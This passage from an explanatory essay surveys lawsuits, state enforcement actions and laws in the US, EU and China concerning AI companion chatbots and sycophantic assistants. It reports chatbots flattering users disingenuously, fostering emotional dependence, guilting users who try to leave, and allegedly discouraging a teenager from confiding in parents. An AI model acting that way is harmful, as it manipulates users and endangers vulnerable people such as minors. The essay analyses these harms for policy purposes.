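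Cases about a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 are harder to fit into design-defect law, because another person's crime comes between the chatbot and the victims. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow, who says ChatGPT helped plan the attack, has told a federal court that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company.

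### The states' suits

Kentucky brought the first state action against an AI chatbot in early 2026, over Character.AI's humanlike design and what the state called inadequate safeguards for minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* says the suit treats ChatGPT as a defective product and accuses the company of deceptive trade practices.

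Florida's complaint calls sycophancy a designed feature of GPT-4o and quotes OpenAI's admission that the model gave "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. Sycophancy is a promising target for a design claim because OpenAI itself went back to a less flattering version. The complaint also claims, much more broadly, that ChatGPT's dangers "outweigh any benefits", which is harder to prove about a product that people use for recipes, code and homework. Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* that a federal judge returned the case to state court in September 2026.

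Eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states' main claim is that OpenAI said its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also say that the company used sycophancy and imitated human emotion to increase engagement and make users dependent, and that some of its safeguards are easy to get around.

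Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want courts to order changes to how ChatGPT works, stronger protections for users, penalties, and damages. Some states also want limits on AI models that can improve themselves, which has little to do with flattery.

OpenAI replied that it already has parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, and that it wants policies for the whole industry rather than one company. It also said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, according to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. Those figures help show that the product is useful, but they are much weaker evidence about a teenager who spends five hours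 a night confiding in it.

These suits are at an early stage, and the states rely mostly on consumer protection law rather than product liability law. Consumer protection laws forbid companies to mislead the public about a dangerous product. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a report from the newsletter Platformer, suggests that the cases may depend on whether judges and juries think OpenAI told the truth. The states therefore do not have to prove that a safer design existed. OpenAI could also answer part of the complaint by changing its advertising without changing the chatbot, unless the courts order design changes.

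### What juries decided about social media

The states have some reason for confidence, because juries in two earlier cases found against social media companies. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for making their platforms addictive. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, it knew they weren't. A judge added $567 million in August, bringing the total to $942 million, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*. That month Meta also ended another trial by agreeing to settle with nearly every state for up to $18 billion and promising stronger safety measures for children.

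The Los Angeles verdict shows that a jury can treat engaging design as negligent. But a social network can switch off autoplay or night-time notifications and still show people the same posts. The closest equivalents in a companion app are replies that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye and questions at the end of every message, which a company can also remove without changing much else. A companion's affection is more like the posts, so the verdict should help people who sue over dark patterns more than people who sue over affection.

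### What liability can and can't do

In the earlier invented example of a core-value conflict, a company weakened a harmful feature only when it bore more than 62.5% of the harm. Ordinary damages may fall far short of that threshold. Suppose one in ten injured people sues, half of those suits succeed, and each winner gets full compensation. The company then bears 5% of the harm, and awards would have to be 12.5 times the actual losses to reach the threshold. This is one argument for punitive damages and for suits by states, which can seek penalties on behalf of people who would never hire a lawyer.

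Lawsuits can also expose evidence that companies would prefer to keep private. Kentucky's complaint against TikTok described the company's internal experiment with time-limit prompts. But a complaint includes only the documents the plaintiff selects, and the rest may stay private if the case settles before trial. Liability may also discourage companies from explaining their mistakes. OpenAI published an unusually frank account of what went wrong with GPT-4o in April 2025, and Florida is now using that account against the company.

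Causation is often the hardest thing to prove. A plaintiff in a civil case must generally show that the product more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose a chatbot's manner raises the rate of some rare harm from 10 to 15 people per million. Among a billion users, 15,000 would be harmed, 5,000 of them because of the chatbot's manner. Each victim would have only a one-in-three chance of being among those 5,000, so none could win on the statistics alone.

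Chat logs can fill that gap, because they may show a model discouraging a particular teenager from talking to their parents. Companies respond with evidence about other parts of the person's life. The two sides in the next social media trials have been arguing over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. OpenAI can also cite research trials such as the one by Kirk and colleagues, in which a month with a warm chatbot did not measurably worsen people's wellbeing. Those research trials mostly recruited ordinary adults, so they can't rule out harm to a teenager in crisis.

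Settlements compensate families sooner and spare them a trial, but they don't establish what makes a chatbot safe. The settlement with Garcia's family left other companies without a ruling on whether a humanlike character is a defect. A settlement can still change products, as Meta's did, but only those of the company that signs it. Levy notes that Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt safety measures similar to its new ones. A company that has agreed to make its product less engaging has an obvious interest in its rivals doing the same.

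Liability also works only if the company can pay. Character.AI's bankruptcy is an example, because US law pauses most private suits against a bankrupt company and makes injured people compete with its other creditors. States can usually keep enforcing their safety laws, but they generally can't collect penalties outside the bankruptcy. A buyer can often take over a product without the previous owner's debts, so an app may stay in use after the company responsible for its past harms can no longer pay for them.

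## What laws and regulators can require

A law can change every competing product at once, whereas a lawsuit changes the product of the company that loses or settles it. This difference matters if companies avoid restricting a popular feature because they expect to lose users to a rival that keeps it.

### Why a company might want a rule

In this invented example, two companies sell rival companion apps, and each must decide whether to restrain its companion, for instance by making it less affectionate. The numbers are yearly profits in millions of dollars, after subtracting losses from lawsuits and damage to reputation.

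| | B restrains its app | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains its app | A earns 4, B earns 4 | A earns 1, B earns 5 |
| A doesn't | A earns 5, B earns 1 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |

Company A earns more if it doesn't restrain its app, whatever B does. It earns 5 instead of 4 if B restrains its own app, and 3 instead of 1 if B doesn't. The same is true for B, so neither company restrains its app and each earns 3, although each would have earned 4 if both had restrained theirs. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

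A law with penalties can get them to the better outcome. For restraint to be A's best choice whatever B does, the expected penalty for breaking the law has to be more than 2, the gap between 3 and 1. If regulators catch only one violation in ten, the fine has to be more than 20.

This could explain why a company would support limits on its own product. OpenAI backed Adam's Law, which restricts chatbots for minors, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. But OpenAI had another reason to back the law, which is named after Adam Raine. His parents are suing the company, so opposing it would have looked bad.

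McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that tech companies are also trying to shape state rules to exempt some key products. In the example, a law that bound A but exempted B would leave A with 1 and B with 5, so A would be worse off than with no law.

The argument fails if users prefer the safer app, because a company that acted alone would then gain customers. For example, De Freitas and colleagues found that guilt-laden goodbyes put people off, so companies already have some reason to drop them.

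The law also fails if users can easily move to a product it doesn't cover. Suppose both companies obey, but so many customers leave for an unregulated foreign app that each company earns only 2. The companies would be worse off than without the law, and the customers who left would be no safer.

Even where the argument works, it shows only that a rule would help the companies. Their profits don't reflect harm to users that never reaches a court, or what users lose if every companion becomes colder. A rule can be worth having even if it lowers profits.

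### Disclosure and crisis protocols

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 American states this year. These are the main rules that legislatures or regulators have adopted, in order of how close they come to a companion's core feature, with their status in December 2026:

| Rule | What it mainly requires or limits | Status |
|---|---|---|
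| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Disclosure that the chatbot is an AI | Applies since August 2026 |
| New York's companion law | Disclosure and crisis protocols | In force |
| California's SB 243 | Disclosure and crisis protocols, with extra duties towards minors | In force since January 2026 |
| Washington's HB 2225 and Oregon's SB 1546 | The same, plus limits on manipulating minors | From January 2027 |
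| California's Adam's Law | Time, memory, flattery and romance, for minors | Signed, with most duties from July 2027 |
| China's Interim Measures | Inducing dependence at any age, and virtual partners for minors | In force since July 2026 |

Disclosure is the most common requirement. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found it in all twelve state laws they compared in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that the European Union's disclosure duty began on 2 August 2026.

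Some laws don't require disclosure to people who already know they are talking to a machine. Article 50 makes an exception where this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. SB 243's general duty applies only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Most users of companion apps are not misled, so these rules may require very little of the apps that people become most attached to. Washington goes further and requires companies to prevent their chatbots from telling any user that they are human.

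All twelve state laws also require a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help. In California, a companion chatbot may not talk to users unless its operator has such a protocol. Under Oregon's law, companies must also use clinical expertise to decide what the chatbot does when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after seeing a helpline number.

A crisis protocol barely changes an AI companion's ordinary conversations, but it doesn't help someone who has stopped seeing friends and never mentions suicide.

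### Limits for minors

Several states also restrict how chatbots may keep children engaged. According to Just Security, the Washington and Oregon laws target tactics such as reward loops and messages in which the chatbot acts as if the user were abandoning it. A company can remove both and still sell a friendly companion.

Connecticut's law is much broader. According to Tobey and colleagues, it forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Language models can produce almost anything if a user tries hard enough, so a cautious company may exclude minors.

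California's Adam's Law comes closest to regulating affection itself. It passed by 39 votes to 0 in the state Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, according to Senator Steve Padilla's office's *A Victory for Children*. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets these defaults for users under 18, which only a parent can change:

- The chatbot doesn't use earlier conversations in new ones, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and 17.
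- The app sends no push notifications.
- A session lasts at most one hour, and total use at most two hours a day.

Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions, or claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship. The chatbot must not encourage a child to rely on it for emotional support, suggest that they need to come back often, or flatter them more than the context warrants.

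A maths tutor can follow all of these rules and still teach maths, but a companion that follows them can't offer much of what makes it a companion. For minors, then, the law largely puts safety ahead of what the companion product sells.

Some of the limits may be less effective than they appear. The two-hour cap applies separately to each company's chatbots, so a teenager using apps from three companies could still chat for six hours a day. Turning off memory may not weaken attachment much, since Kirk and colleagues found that it had little effect in their trial of adults.

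The statute's wording also seems to leave a six-month gap in California's protections for minors. The law takes effect in January 2027 and deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, which include a break reminder every three hours, but the new protections do not start until July. The general rules on disclosure and suicide will continue to apply.

According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), companies can avoid most of the new duties by excluding minors, but they then have to check users' ages and explain how they do it. This option would probably appeal more to an AI companion company with few young customers than to OpenAI, which wants students to use ChatGPT.

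A company that doesn't want to check ages can instead apply the children's protections to everyone. That might be simpler for a homework app, but a company selling simulated partners would have to give up its product.

New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2026 that would ban companion chatbots for minors, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). The bill needs the governor's approval to become law.

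Several proposals are before Congress. One, from Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff, responds partly to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Another would prohibit romantic interactions between chatbots and children (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026).

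The House and Senate have disagreed about how strict online safety rules for children should be. The House passed a package of measures in late June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee later advanced four proposals of its own, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

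A federal law could also weaken protections that states have passed. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care but override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A single national standard would help with the competition problem if it were strict enough to change what companies do.

### China's limits for everyone

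China's Interim Measures, which five government agencies issued in April 2026, restrict emotional dependence among adults as well as children. They apply to services that offer sustained emotional interaction while imitating a person's character, thinking and way of communicating. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research tools are exempt unless they involve such interaction. A study assistant could therefore lose its exemption if students regularly confided in it.

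Article 8 contains the central rule, but translations of it differ on an important conjunction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists excessively catering to users, inducing dependence or addiction, "and" damaging users' real relationships. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) uses "or" before the last item.

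If a violation requires all three elements, a company may use flattery to make users dependent as long as it doesn't harm their relationships, but if any one element is enough, excessive flattery alone breaks the rule. A full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa supports the first, narrower reading, because it describes catering that causes dependence and thereby harms relationships.

Article 10 bars companies from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. This rule covers intent, which a regulator might establish from internal targets or messages. But a company can create dependence without aiming to, by giving users what they rate most highly.

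Other articles are more specific:

- Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and they need a parent's consent to offer other companion services to children under 14.
- When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation.
- After every two hours of continuous use, the service must remind the user how long they have been on it. If it detects excessive dependence, it must also show a prominent notice that the replies come from an AI.
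- If someone appears to be in immediate danger of suicide, the company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.
- A company that plans to close a service must tell users in advance where possible.

Some English summaries tie the two-hour reminder to people who already seem dependent. In City-Yuwa's translation it covers everyone.

The rule about leaving would prohibit such clingy goodbyes, so it is a good example of a separable mitigation that a law can require.

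Companies must also submit a safety assessment when they launch a companion service, add related features, make major technical changes, or reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers matters such as crisis response, training data, users' ages and how long they spend on the service. Just Security points out that emotional dependence has no category of its own. Time spent is a poor measure of it, because a long chat can be harmless.

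China's fines are small. A company that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000). The maximum rises to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if the violation endangers someone's life or health and has harmful consequences. Adam's Law allows penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, so a violation affecting six children could bring a penalty equal to the Chinese maximum.

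But Chinese regulators can also order a company to stop offering the service, and app stores must refuse or remove apps that break the rules. For a business that sells only companionship, these measures are a much more serious threat than the fine.

The final text is milder than the draft that *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) described in February. It drops the draft's requirement that a human take over when a user clearly raised self-harm, and its ban on chatbots imitating an elderly user's relatives. The draft also required companies to get consent before training models on users' conversations, while the final rule requires separate consent only for sensitive personal information.

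The Chinese government's Measures also encourage companies to expand companion services for the elderly, even though Wang Zhechen, a psychologist at Fudan University, told Xinhua that older people and children are especially prone to becoming attached. He attributed this to AI being always available, endlessly patient and unfailingly compliant (Xinhua, *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots*, 2026). The Measures are meant to preserve the benefits of those qualities while preventing the dependence they may cause, which is possible only if companies can provide one without the other.

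China's older ban on pornographic content, which Article 8 repeats, may conflict more directly with what many adults want. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* reports that in 2023 the developer MiniMax removed a companion app called Glow from several app stores over such content. Its product manager said that 80% of users had suggestive or explicit conversations with the companions they created.

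Sixth Tone also reports that several other chatbots received an influx of users after Doubao and Qwen removed their personas. The companies that restrained their products most lost customers to rivals, much as in the two-firm example. But those rivals had to follow the same law, and some began asking for identity documents. Whether users ended up safer depends on how strictly regulators treat the smaller apps.

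### Laws on manipulation, consumers and data

The European Union has no equivalent of China's rule, but its broader laws might cover a manipulative AI companion. Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans, among other things, AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort someone's behaviour. The ban applies only if the techniques appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

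A companion that talks a suicidal user out of calling for help could well meet that test. A goodbye that guilts the user into sending one or two more messages probably wouldn't, because the harm is too small unless the pattern continues for months. Ordinary affection is an even harder case, because someone who knowingly pays for a simulated partner has not obviously been deceived, even if they later become dependent.

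Article 5 also bans exploiting vulnerabilities that come from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. This clearly covers children and might cover a lonely widower, but the Act doesn't mention loneliness, so a regulator would have to argue that his isolation counts as such a situation.

European consumer law forbids unfair practices that distort people's decisions as customers. It fits a chatbot that tells users it will be hurt unless they buy it a gift, and may also fit one that uses guilt to stop them from cancelling a subscription. It is less suited to a companion chatbot that people use too much simply because they enjoy it.

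Data protection law has already had more effect on companion apps. Italy's regulator issued an order against Replika in 2023 and fined Luka, the company behind the app, €5 million in 2025. The regulator found that Luka lacked a proper legal basis for using people's data, gave them inadequate information, and did not check ages even though it said minors could not use the service.

A data regulator can demand a lawful reason for storing intimate conversations, and a company can comply without changing how affectionate its AI companion is. But the regulator has no obvious way to decide how much affection is too much.

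In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they assess and limit the risks of chatbots that act as companions. These orders collect information and don't accuse anyone of breaking the law. Just Security reported that nearly a year later, the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action. The inquiry could still be valuable if the Commission published what the companies know about users' dependence on chatbots, because most of that evidence is private.

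### Defining dependence without covering every chatbot

A regulator can check whether an app showed a reminder after two hours, but checking whether the app made someone dependent is much harder, since even researchers measure dependence mostly with questionnaires.

Hong Yanqing, a Chinese legal scholar who helps draft technical standards, proposed defining a simpler concept, "emotional interaction". As Singer and Sheehan explain, a conversation would count if it met two of three conditions: the system recognises the user's emotions, that recognition affects its replies, and it uses a structured empathetic style.

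This test is easier to apply than one for dependence, but it could cover the wrong products. ChatGPT detects signs of emotional distress and changes its reply in response, so a safety feature might bring an ordinary assistant under the rules for companions. A company could avoid those rules by removing the feature. Hong made his proposal for the draft Measures, and a final standard could exclude safety systems.

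The Chinese scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) criticise the final Measures for similar reasons. In a law journal article on precise regulation, they argue that the key concepts need clearer definitions. They also think the Measures identify vulnerable people too crudely and should consider mental state. Considering mental state would direct protection towards people who need it, but it would also require companies to learn more about each user's mental state.

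California defines companion chatbots by what they can do. Its laws cover systems that give humanlike responses, can sustain a relationship across several conversations and can meet someone's social needs. Eichen and Leong conclude that this definition probably includes some general assistants, even if their makers never intended them as companions.

A definition based on capability prevents a company from avoiding the rules by calling its companion an assistant, but it may also impose limits on people who only want help with a spreadsheet. China's exemptions avoid that problem when an assistant stays in its role, but the company may not learn that someone has become attached until after months of conversation. One compromise would be to apply basic rules, such as those covering users who want to leave or are in crisis, to every general chatbot, and to reserve limits on affection for products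 or modes that offer a relationship.

### Adult choice, free speech and privacy

American and Chinese rules differ in how much they let adults decide for themselves. Xin Yanyan (2026), comparing New York's and California's laws with the Chinese draft, writes that the American approach leaves the form and depth of an artificial relationship to the user, with the law intervening mainly to prevent extreme outcomes such as suicide. The Chinese approach is based on the assumption that users are vulnerable within the relationship and that the state should protect their ties to other people.

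Adults have a strong claim to choose an AI companion that others consider unhealthy, just as they may choose to spend every evening playing video games. The claim is weaker when the product undermines that choice, because a right to continue is of little use to someone who wants to stop and can't. Evidence that many users are in this position would support limits for adults much better than evidence that they chat for hours.

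Restricting AI companions also doesn't remove the loneliness that leads some people to use them. Zhang (2026), in *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void*, argues that policymakers should find ways to support people who are looking for comfort. A restriction may still be justified, but its effect depends partly on whether lonely people can find better support elsewhere.

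In the United States, limits on how affectionate a chatbot can be may also conflict with free speech. When Judge Conway let Megan Garcia's case continue, she left open whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. If it is, courts would probably examine a ban on flattery or romantic language more strictly than a one-hour limit on sessions, because the ban restricts what the chatbot says.

Laws meant to protect children face this difficulty too. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, despite the burden on adults. States may therefore find it easier to keep minors away from sexual chatbots than to stop a chatbot from telling a 16-year-old that it cares about them.

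Age checks reduce everyone's privacy, including that of adults whom the law isn't meant to restrict. Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that lawmakers are copying ineffective measures from social media, including age verification and blanket bans, and should focus on parental controls and targeted safeguards.

California has tried to limit the loss of privacy from age checks. People enter their age when they set up a device, and the operating system later gives apps only their age group, which is one of four. This doesn't work for some chatbots that people open in a web browser. In those cases, proposed state rules would allow facial age estimates, identity documents or cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else.

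The cryptographic method would suit companion apps best, because users would not have to hand over a passport. But stronger identification doesn't prevent all evasion. Even with China's national identity system, minors can still register with an adult's identity or phone number, as Just Security notes.

### What a law can settle

A law can make competing companies limit the same feature at the same time, ban tricks that keep people from leaving, and require companies to test whether their safeguards work. Adam's Law begins to require such testing. From 2029, independent auditors must describe the tests companies ran to see whether their measures reduced harm to children. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032.

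Better evidence would settle only some disputes about dependence. Suppose a year-long trial found that a less affectionate AI companion prevented serious dependence in one user out of 100 and left 20 others somewhat lonelier. Lawmakers would know much more about each version's effects, but they would still have to decide whether protecting that one person justified making the other 20 lonelier, and whether users should have been allowed to decide for themselves.
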